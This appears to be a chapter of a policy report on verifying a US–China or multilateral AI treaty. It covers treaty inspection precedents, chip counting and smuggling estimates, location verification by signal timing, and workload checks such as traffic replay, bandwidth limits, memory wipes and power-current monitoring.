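To find out how inspection differs between treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. They distinguished between inspectors sent by the parties themselves, by a new organisation that the treaty creates, and by an existing organisation. They report three findings:

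- **Bilateral treaties rely on the parties' own inspectors.** This is so in 95% of cases. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral ones.
- **Only bilateral treaties protect national technical means.** All ten clauses that forbid interference with them are in bilateral treaties, as are all seven that prohibit concealment.
- **Institutions use more remote monitoring.** Their inspectors use tools such as cameras and seals that transmit data eight to nine times as often as inspectors from the parties do.

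The study concludes that a multilateral AI treaty would need a new inspectorate to monitor computing continuously from a distance and visit sites when something looked wrong. For an agreement between Washington and Beijing alone, however, precedent strongly favours inspectors from the two governments. The study came out of a two-day research event, and its figures record what treaties provided for, which may differ from what worked.

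That arrangement lasts only while both governments want it. Russia halted American inspections under New START in August 2022. The following February it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. China was never a party to New START or the 1987 treaty, so neither shows that it would accept American inspectors. The IAEA is also a weak precedent, because the five officially recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, let it inspect only selected facilities, under voluntary agreements.

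### How far does the nuclear analogy hold?

Inspectors can count AI chips as they count warheads or containers of uranium, so much of the IAEA's accounting method should work for chips. It would not work for the models that run on them, because inspectors detect stolen uranium by finding that some is missing, and copying a model leaves the original in place. A country can prove that it has destroyed a particular bomb, but deleting a model's weights does not prove that no other copy exists.

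Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point out that sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. The contrast is weaker for nuclear reactors and chemical plants, which have civilian uses too and which inspectors have dealt with for decades. But turning nuclear material into a bomb means moving and processing it, which takes time and can leave traces. A data centre operator can switch from permitted to forbidden work by loading different software, and the chips look the same afterwards. An inspector may then have to judge whether the resulting model is dangerous, which is harder than testing for a banned substance.

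Another difference is that governments own their missiles and can order their armed forces to admit inspectors, while private companies own most AI chips. A treaty would need national laws to make those companies cooperate. The chemical industry already accepts international inspection, which is one reason Andersson Sundén and colleagues would model an AI inspectorate on the OPCW. The new inspectorate might struggle to recruit. They say that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Its procedures would also become outdated quickly, because AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures have stayed largely the same since 1997.

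Daley calls the analogy between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear treaties worked partly because both sides accepted that they were evenly matched and that each could destroy the other. A country that expects its lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly has no such reason to accept monitoring. Daley therefore considers a weaker bargain, in which the two countries would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without limiting what either could build. This would suit rivals that both expect to keep developing AI and doubt that a small lead would last.

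Even this bargain might become harder to keep as AI analysis improves. Better analysis would help inspectors detect violations, but it would also help them work out a rival's secrets from the same data, so the rival might let them see less.

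## Can a country's AI chips and data centres be counted?

Governments could probably count most of the world's AI chips, because a few companies make nearly all of them and keep records of who bought them. Chips missing from those records would be harder to count. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the task into tracking new chips, finding existing ones and making sure declared ones are used within the rules. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most AI work.) They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because smaller and smaller sites will be able to break the rules as algorithms and hardware improve. Yet the eight proposals they reviewed focus more on monitoring declared chips than on finding hidden ones.

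### From factory to scrapyard

An AI chip begins as part of a silicon wafer. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced wafers, using printing machines that only ASML supplies, so inspectors at a few factories could record how many wafers go in and how many working chips come out. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today.

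Packaging joins the processor to stacks of fast memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. Inspectors could therefore check the wafer count against memory deliveries. If TSMC reported enough wafers for 1 million chips but the memory makers had delivered enough memory for 1.2 million, inspectors would need an explanation for the difference. Epoch AI, a research group, already makes outside estimates of the wafers, memory and packaging that go into chips for NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon, but not for Chinese designers such as Huawei.

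Inspectors also need to know who will end up with a chip. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Counting every chip at the factory would not have prevented this, because the name on the order was false.

A chip sale leaves invoices, payments, export licences and customs declarations. Outsiders see few of these, so Epoch AI uses companies' revenues, average prices and public statements to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. In the figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to a particular company. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Inspectors who could read the sellers'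 ledgers should be able to match considerably more chips to their owners.

Inspectors at a data centre can count the chips, record their serial numbers and install cameras to show whether any are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that countries could start doing this immediately, since it requires access but no new technology.

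A count can show that chips are unaccounted for, but not where they are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors by November 2025. When NVIDIA catalogued Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The count could not show whether the other 50,000 or so had gone to China or were in a warehouse.

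*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however many times it is resold. An owner could also report a chip as scrapped and keep using it, so inspectors would have to watch its destruction or collect the remains.

### What smuggling reveals about tracking

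The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which gives some idea of how well tracking works when the buyer does not cooperate. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China. That would be about 3% of the world's total computing power from AI chips and roughly a third of China's.

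Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and press reports said had left the legal supply chain, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by how much each sells. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Some cases appear in both, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the estimates were independent.

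The 90% confidence interval for the combined estimate runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because the share of smuggling that is detected is unknown. Epoch AI's central guess for that share is 25%, which draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion of NVIDIA chips through a front company. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* describes how the authorities also hid tracking devices in selected shipments to catch smugglers. The trackers can expose a smuggling route, but only if officials already suspect the shipment.

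On 3 December 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He had not previously acknowledged that NVIDIA's advanced chips were reaching China this way, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). He maintained that NVIDIA had complied with export controls. Chips could be smuggled even if it had, because server makers, cloud companies and brokers handle them after NVIDIA has sold them.

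A treaty that let Chinese companies buy chips openly would probably make those chips easier to count, since legal sales leave records. The United States moved in that direction in January 2026, when it eased licensing for chips such as NVIDIA's H200, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Chips already smuggled would remain unrecorded unless their owners declared them, and the Chinese government may not know where they all are.

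Epoch AI's figures also leave out chips abroad that Chinese companies rent over the internet, which American rules generally allow. A verifier counting only the chips in China would miss them.

### Why not look for the buildings?

Most researchers would rather track chips than search for hidden data centres. One reason is the narrow supply chain. Scher and Thiergart also point out that covert buildings may be hard to detect, and that a country which spread its training across many sites might not need a conspicuous building. Existing records support this preference. Epoch AI matched 78% of chips to an owner, but could place only 15% of them in a known data centre. It looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) catalogued more than 500 systems from public data and estimated that they made up 10–20% of the world's capacity.

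Cooling equipment usually reveals a data centre in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and must shed that much heat, yet the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers are unusual on a building that small. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier identified every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones.

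The table combines their description of each size of site with a calculation of how long two training runs would take there. The calculation assumes that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and that training uses 40% of that capacity.

| H100s at the site | Power | What an observer might see | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant, difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 29 days |
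| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 9½ months | 79 years |

The usefulness of satellites therefore depends on where negotiators set the limit. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four set a strict cap on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A site just small enough to avoid detection by satellite would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 80 chips could exceed within a year without being detected by satellite.

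Electricity records have a similar weakness, because cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and many factories use a steady amount of power day and night, just as data centres do. Investigators could work through the data centres that draw more than 10 MW, which one study estimated to number between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. But 10,000 to 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 MW, and so do millions of other businesses. The method also needs the electricity company's cooperation, and a site with its own generators may not appear in the records.

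Intelligence agencies can look for human sources instead. People have to build the site, deliver the chips and run the training, and any of them might talk, as the defectors from Biopreparat did. But a smaller site employs fewer people and leaves fewer permits and purchase orders.

Counting is harder if the owner is trying to hide chips or data centres. *AI 2040* describes a hypothetical secret Chinese project beneath a hydroelectric dam. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They take their 10 MW threshold for reliable satellite detection from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

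### Asking a chip where it is

Location verification works by timing a chip's reply to a message. A trusted server at a known place sends the message, and the chip answers with a code that only its own secret key can produce. Because nothing travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

**maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the sender. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, so the true distance is probably under 1,000 km.

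Suppose an exporter sells a chip to a company in Malaysia and the trusted server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. A reply in 5 milliseconds would mean the chip was within 750 km of the server, and therefore not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. A reply in 40 milliseconds would prove much less, because the chip might be in China or might be in Malaysia on a slow network. Using several servers narrows down the area.

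GPS would be a poor substitute. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

A cheat can delay a chip's answer but cannot make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. However, anyone who extracts the chip's key could put it in a device in Malaysia that answers on the chip's behalf while the chip itself works in China. To prevent this, Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, identify each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a key. They matched chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests. A smuggler can also keep the chip offline, which would alert the authorities but not reveal where it was.

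CSET compared this method with alternatives such as video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software. It concluded that timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, would be the most robust and feasible. Timed replies cost less than inspections and scale better to large numbers of chips. CSET suggests letting companies try different methods before regulators choose one, and having a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

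*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a software-only location verification system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". It also says the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention, and expects it mainly to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* similarly argues that even an imperfect system would let officials act sooner.

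That may be good enough against smugglers, but a treaty's checks would have to work against a government that can take chips apart in a well-equipped laboratory. Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against tampering before anyone could rely on them to verify a treaty.

NVIDIA has developed software that estimates a chip's location from such delays, starting with its Blackwell chips, according to the news report *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*. Customers install the software themselves, and a smuggler presumably would not install it.

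### How much computing power could a country hide?

*AI 2040* estimates that the United States and China could track down all but 1.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the reasoning, most chips are in huge data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC. Inspectors at the factories would then track every new chip. In *AI 2040*'s optimistic case, the low end of its 80% confidence interval, only 0.1% of the world's computing power would escape monitoring.

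These are forecasters' estimates of a system that nobody has built. Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious. They think investigators could identify the owners of many of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI did not match to a company. That would leave about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

How much these percentages matter depends on what the hidden chips could do. The next table rounds the world's stock to 20 million chips and keeps the earlier assumptions about speed and use. A hidden 1% would be 200,000 chips, which would perform 8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. At that rate, they would take 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, to perform 10²⁶ operations.

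| Share hidden | Chips | Time for a 10²⁶ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (rough upper bound, Koopmanschap and Barten) | 1,000,000 | 3 days |
| 1.5% (*AI 2040* estimate) | 300,000 | 10 days |
| 1% | 200,000 | 15 days |
| 0.1% (*AI 2040* optimistic case) | 20,000 | 145 days |

Developers increasingly use less precise arithmetic, which could halve these times. Even in the optimistic case, the hidden chips could reach the 10²⁴ limit in a day and a half.

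However, the calculation assumes that all the hidden chips train a model together at full efficiency. A single site with 200,000 chips would need about 200 MW, which would be hard to hide. To keep each site under 10 MW, a country would need more than 20 sites, and the links between them would slow training. More sites would also make discovery more likely. If each of 20 sites had an independent 10% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one would be discovered is about 88%.

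Percentages can also mislead because the stock is growing. *AI 2040* assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, ten times the number in the table. A hidden 0.1% of those could finish the 10²⁶ run in 15 days. An early agreement would therefore leave fewer chips to hide. Once inspectors tracked every new chip, only the declared stock could grow.

*AI 2040* calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Such a project could speed up by copying better algorithms from declared projects, which is one reason Plan A relies more on new chips than on new algorithms for progress. But Plan A also makes research public, so a secret project would still have plenty of research to copy.

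### Obstacles in the United States, the EU and China

Location verification is close to becoming law in the United States, but only for exports. The Trump administration recommended exploring it in July 2025 (TimesLIVE, *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips*, 2025). The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, every advanced chip exported or transferred abroad would need a mechanism for checking whether someone had diverted it, starting within a year of enactment.

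The Commerce Department could choose the mechanism, so the law would not necessarily require timed replies. One option is "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman objects that this wording does not require surprise visits, and owners who know when auditors are coming can move chips in or out.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's staff privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA has not confirmed this.

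Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the House had added the Chip Security Act to its annual defence bill and that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days.

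The act would not help China count the chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is. Some of those chips belong to intelligence agencies. In May 2026 Ynet's *Not tanks or jets* reported that the White House had approved a classified $9 billion request to buy AI chips for agencies including the CIA. China would want to count the agencies' chips, but the US government would be reluctant to allow it.

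The European Union has far less to count. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres appear to have less computing power combined than one Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Europe matters more as the home of ASML, whose sales records would help inspectors find every factory capable of making advanced chips.

Outsiders do not agree on how much AI computing power China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the question as unanswered and tries two ways of estimating the total. One adds up every chip that China might have bought, made or smuggled, and the other works back from the computing power its AI models would need.

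China's domestic chip production makes the uncertainty worse. Huawei designs AI chips and the Chinese company SMIC manufactures them, so these chips do not appear in the records of NVIDIA or TSMC. China still depends on imported equipment and memory for advanced chips, so the suppliers' records offer a partial check. As that dependence declines, a verifier would increasingly need inspectors inside Chinese factories.

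Every country also has chips that predate any tracking system. Some have passed through several owners, and some belonged to companies that no longer exist. Owners could declare these chips when an agreement began, but a verifier would have no complete list to check the declarations against.

Chinese officials are also suspicious of American tracking features. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chips, according to Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the Chip Security Act as part of a wider American effort to monitor chips throughout their working lives. Mandatory tracking could also push buyers towards Huawei, whose chips would not respond to American servers.

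An agreement would therefore need a method that did not require China to trust NVIDIA's software or the United States to trust Huawei's. On-site counts are the obvious candidate, since each government could send its own inspectors. Scher and Thiergart also mention fitting a separate processor beside each existing chip to report the chip's location. The two countries might design that processor together, but they would still have to inspect each other's data centres to install it.

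## Can a verifier tell what the chips are doing?

A verifier can know where a chip is without knowing what it is doing. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report. A company that has promised to stop training can claim that its chips only answer customers' questions, and the chips look the same whether or not the claim is true. Researchers call the problem of checking such claims workload verification.

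### Six sources of evidence

A verifier has to establish that a data centre's declared work follows the rules and that the data centre does no undeclared work. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues described six layers of evidence that could cover both, three of which depend on technology and three on people.

| Layer | How it would work | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Security functions built into the chip log its activity | Fullest view of what the chip does | The verifier may not trust the chip's maker, and insecure chips may need replacing |
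| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, and analysts compare it with the declared work | Can fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Meters show how much work the chips did in total, and trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | Can fit existing chips | Needs separate trusted computers and has unsolved technical problems |
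| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
| Intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted messages | Needs no consent | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

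Baker and colleagues think that any one of these layers, fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover each other's weak points. If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it 12.5% of the time. In practice, the layers would not be fully independent, because someone who bribed the guards at a data centre could tamper with both the taps and the sensors.

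The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They designed the scheme for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months, so it does not cover the 16-chip clusters that Scher and colleagues' treaty would regulate.

### Recording the work and replaying a sample

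Cankaya has drafted a design that shows how taps and trusted computers might work together. Suppose a data centre says it used an approved model to answer a customer's question. A network tap, a small device attached to the cable, copies the question on its way in and the answer on its way out. The tap turns this copy into a code called a hash, which serves as a cryptographic commitment. It signs the hash and gives the verifier only that, while the data centre keeps the record itself. Changing one letter of the record would produce a different hash, and there is no known practical way to make a second record that matches the first hash.

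Later, the verifier picks a few codes at random and asks for the records behind them. The data centre enters those records into a sealed-off computer, which asks the approved model the same question again. If the answers match, the declared computation explains the traffic, whereas the approved model should fail to reproduce traffic that came from a training run. The verifier learns only what the two sides have agreed to disclose, as long as both can accept whoever controls the replay machine. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace this replay. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes advances in using them to prove which model gave an answer.

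The data centre does not know in advance which records it will have to produce, so all of them have to be able to pass a check. It cannot switch the taps off either, because the verifier would notice that the codes had stopped arriving. To cheat, it would have to make the taps issue codes for false records that could survive a replay. Cankaya wants the taps to be simple devices that nobody can reprogram, and wants several from different suppliers to compute the same codes so that a compromised one stands out. A government could still build a replica of the system and practise in secret until it found an attack that worked.

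Cankaya thinks governments and companies will want the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. It would use existing types of components so that installation would take weeks or months. He presents this as a working draft and asks specialists to point out its mistakes.

### How small can the sample be?

If the verifier replays a fraction *p* of all computations, chosen at random, a single forbidden computation escapes with probability 1 − *p*. Two escape with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and so on. For *k* forbidden computations:

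**chance that all of them escape = (1 − p)ᵏ**

| Forbidden computations | Chance that all escape if the verifier replays 0.1% | Chance that all escape if the verifier replays 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 50,000 | Practically zero | 0.7% |

In Gan's model of an AI pause, a 32% chance of detection was enough to make cheating unprofitable. A verifier that replays 0.1% of the work has that chance of catching a cheat who must run about 390 forbidden computations.

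Training a large model needs far more than that. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. A 1,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion weights would then take about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. Splitting a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP into pieces of that size would produce 5 billion pieces, and replaying one in a thousand would almost certainly catch some of them. The agreement would have to limit how much work one record can cover, because a cheat could otherwise pack the whole run into a few enormous records and would probably escape detection.

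Sampling works much less well against a banned use of a lawful model. Someone who asks once for help with a biological weapon has a 99.9% chance of escaping a 0.1% sample. The verifier would have to examine far more of the traffic to find that request, and read it as well as replay it.

The replay machine can be fairly small. Repeating 0.1% of the work takes about 0.1% of the data centre's computing power, or 1% if the machine uses different chips and is ten times less efficient.

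### Complete records and repeatable answers

The formula covers only the computations that the verifier has on record. Work sent over an extra cable without a tap, or work that never leaves a rack of chips, would fall outside it however large the sample was. Cankaya therefore assumes that monitors continuously watch who enters the building, which devices they touch and how the taps are wired. Inspectors would also check randomly chosen components. Wiping memory, measuring electric current and limiting data links are other ways to close this gap.

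The formula also assumes that an honest computation gives the same result when repeated. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order in which they add them can change the total. A computer that keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 in that order gets 100, but if it adds the two small numbers first it gets 101. Data centres process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order of the sums, so the same model occasionally gives a different answer to the same question.

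Software that fixes the order already exists and seems to slow the work by only a few per cent. The verifier could instead accept small differences, but a cheat could use them to smuggle out data.

Some honest replays would still fail because of faulty hardware or software. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of computations a day. If the verifier replayed 5 million of them and one in a million failed for an innocent reason, it would have to explain five mismatches a day. He wants tests before deployment to identify the usual causes of such failures.

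### Slowing the links between racks

A verifier can also make training impractical without reading any of the traffic. When a large model is trained, thousands of chips each process part of the data, then exchange corrections to the model's weights before continuing together. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per correction, a full update is a terabyte. Answering a question requires no such exchange between racks if the software keeps each answer's working data inside one rack.

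The AI Futures Project's plan would remove the fast network that links racks for training and limit the slower one that carries questions and answers. At 10 megabytes a second, a one-terabyte training update would take about 28 hours to send. The same link could carry more than 1,600 answers of a thousand words every second, at about 6 kilobytes each. If each training step took ten seconds of computing and then had to wait 28 hours for the update, training would be about 10,000 times slower.

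However, some training methods need much less communication, which weakens the limit. If one of them cut the traffic a thousandfold without harming the model, the slowdown in this example would drop from 10,000 times to 11 times. Published tests of these methods have used smaller models and fewer groups of chips than a frontier developer would, so it is uncertain how well the methods work at the largest scale. A verifier would have to keep reviewing the limit as the methods improved.

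The limit would also obstruct some lawful work. Sixteen high-definition video streams, at 5 megabits a second each, would fill the link. Services that generate video would need a higher limit on outgoing data, and AI agents that process video from a screen or camera would need a higher limit on incoming data. Raising either limit would leave more bandwidth for training.

Even so, a slow link has a considerable advantage in an agreement between rivals. The inspector only has to check the wiring and the speed, so neither side has to reveal its models, code or customers' questions.

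### Wiping the memory

A rack that cannot send much data can still store it, so an operator could secretly change a model over several weeks and send out the result slowly. Wiping everything in the rack at regular intervals, then reloading only approved software and weights, would interrupt this.

To check that the rack's memory has been erased, the verifier chooses data to fill it. Once the data is loaded, the verifier requests pieces of it from random places and allows little time for the reply. If the right pieces come back in time, the data must be taking up nearly all the memory, which leaves little room for anything else.

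A first test suggests that the method is too slow for regular use. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports experiments on NVIDIA's H200 chips and estimates that wiping a newer GB200 rack would take about 24 hours, mostly because writing data to the disks is slow. Even then, some memory would remain unwiped, because disks have spare capacity that the computer cannot normally reach. Across a rack, this might total more than 100 terabytes, enough for about a hundred copies of a trillion-weight model.

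Keeping the disks outside the racks might solve both problems. Amodo Design estimates that wiping one tray of GB200 chips with no disks in it would take about 43 minutes. If all the trays could be wiped at the same time, once a day, the rack would lose 3% of its working time.

Wiping and slow links would work better together. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack can send 864 gigabytes a day, so a daily wipe would erase a one-terabyte update before the rack finished sending it. More frequent wipes would allow only smaller updates, although a training method that needed little communication might still get some through.

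### Measuring the electric current

The current a chip draws depends on the work it is doing. The chip reports its own power use and temperature, but its owner could falsify those readings. A verifier can instead measure the current with a probe clamped around the supply cable.

Gargiulo and Kulp, and separately Rahman and Tajdari, built detectors that learned from labelled examples of AI training and other work. They were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary tests, but much less reliable against some disguises they had not learned to recognise, with detection falling to 43% in the worst case. The detector in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of cheating.

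Kimpson attached a probe to one NVIDIA H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of its current, at about 200,000 readings a second. The GPU ran a small language model with 168 million weights. The recordings covered permitted activity (reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle), undisguised training, and training disguised in five ways.

The detector divided the recordings into five-second windows and scored each one by how far it differed from the permitted work. It flagged windows that scored above a threshold, which was chosen using a second set of recordings of permitted work. For continuous monitoring, a new five-second window started every second. The detector raised an alarm when it had flagged three of five consecutive windows, so that one odd reading would not set it off.

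The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in each of the five ways. On a separate test day, the monitor found all 188 episodes of training hidden within permitted inference. The episodes lasted between five seconds and four minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was three seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

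These results are less conclusive than they look. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and generated answers for less than half an hour. There were no alarms while it generated answers, but with so little data the true alarm rate could still be as high as six an hour. All 188 episodes used the same kind of disguise. Kimpson measured the 99.9% detection rate on recordings from the development stage, so detection might be lower on new ones.

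The method depends on an accurate reference recording of permitted work, and Kimpson tested what happens when the recording is wrong. If it leaves out a type of permitted work, the error is usually obvious. A monitor trained without data from an idle GPU raised an alarm 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle.

A corrupted recording is more dangerous because the monitor can fail without any visible sign. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed all of one disguised run and raised no extra alarms on permitted work. An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one test, the recordings used to set the threshold included idle time, but those the detector learned from did not, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

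The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and later test the monitor on work known to be training. In the idle-time case, this test would have revealed the fault at once, because the monitor flagged only 0.17% of the windows of undisguised training. The test would not have revealed the corrupted threshold, because that monitor still caught undisguised training almost every time, so a useful test has to resemble the disguised training that the verifier is worried about.

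The reference recordings also have to cover several days. In a rough check, a reference recorded on one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

### From one GPU to a data centre

Kimpson's experiment shows that, for one small model on one GPU, current alone can separate permitted work from training, even when the detector has been given no examples of training. Commercial data centres run many models, and demand changes from minute to minute. The reference would have to include every kind of permitted work, and this greater variety might make disguised training harder to distinguish. Even in this experiment, some windows of permitted work scored as more suspicious than the least suspicious window of disguised training.

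If each GPU raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 an hour. The verifier might respond only when many GPUs raised alarms together, since a large training run needs many GPUs, but Kimpson did not test this or try using one probe on several GPUs. In separate work with Baker and Graham, Kimpson used simulated power readings for a whole data centre, and a detector found training hidden in declared inference, though a simulation is weaker evidence than a measurement at a working site.

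The disguises in Kimpson's experiment did not adapt to the detector, but a government could obtain the same detector and adjust a disguise until it worked. The experiment also left out the disguise that had most weakened the earlier detectors.

Even when the monitor works, an alarm shows only that the GPU did something its operator had not declared, which does not prove a violation. Scientific computing unrelated to AI also sets it off. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to questions before anyone makes an accusation.

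Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that a power reading puts a much tighter limit on hidden computing once the verifier can rerun the declared work. A meter alone might show that a site used a plausible amount of electricity. By rerunning the work, the verifier can estimate how much it should have used and ask about any difference.

### Only inference, or some training too?

Slow links and regular wiping would cripple permitted training as well as forbidden training, so they suit a site that has agreed to do no training. Replay is also easier for inference than for training. The verifier can repeat an answer using a fixed model and a question that is usually a few kilobytes long. Repeating one step of training requires everything the system was storing at that moment, which can exceed 10 terabytes for a large model. The verifier then has to decide whether the training was permitted.

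*AI 2040* would therefore start with checks that data centres do only inference, and add verified training later. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against putting most technical and political effort into the first step. Lui sees some use in inference-only checks and accepts that verifying training is probably harder. But inference-only checks support a complete pause on training, while verifying training would let some of it continue.

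That difference matters to governments because a complete pause would also stop companies from training medical models or retraining a model to remove a dangerous flaw. A government that might accept a limit on training could reject a complete ban. Plan A calls for many years of slower progress, so its inspectors would have to check training for most of that time.

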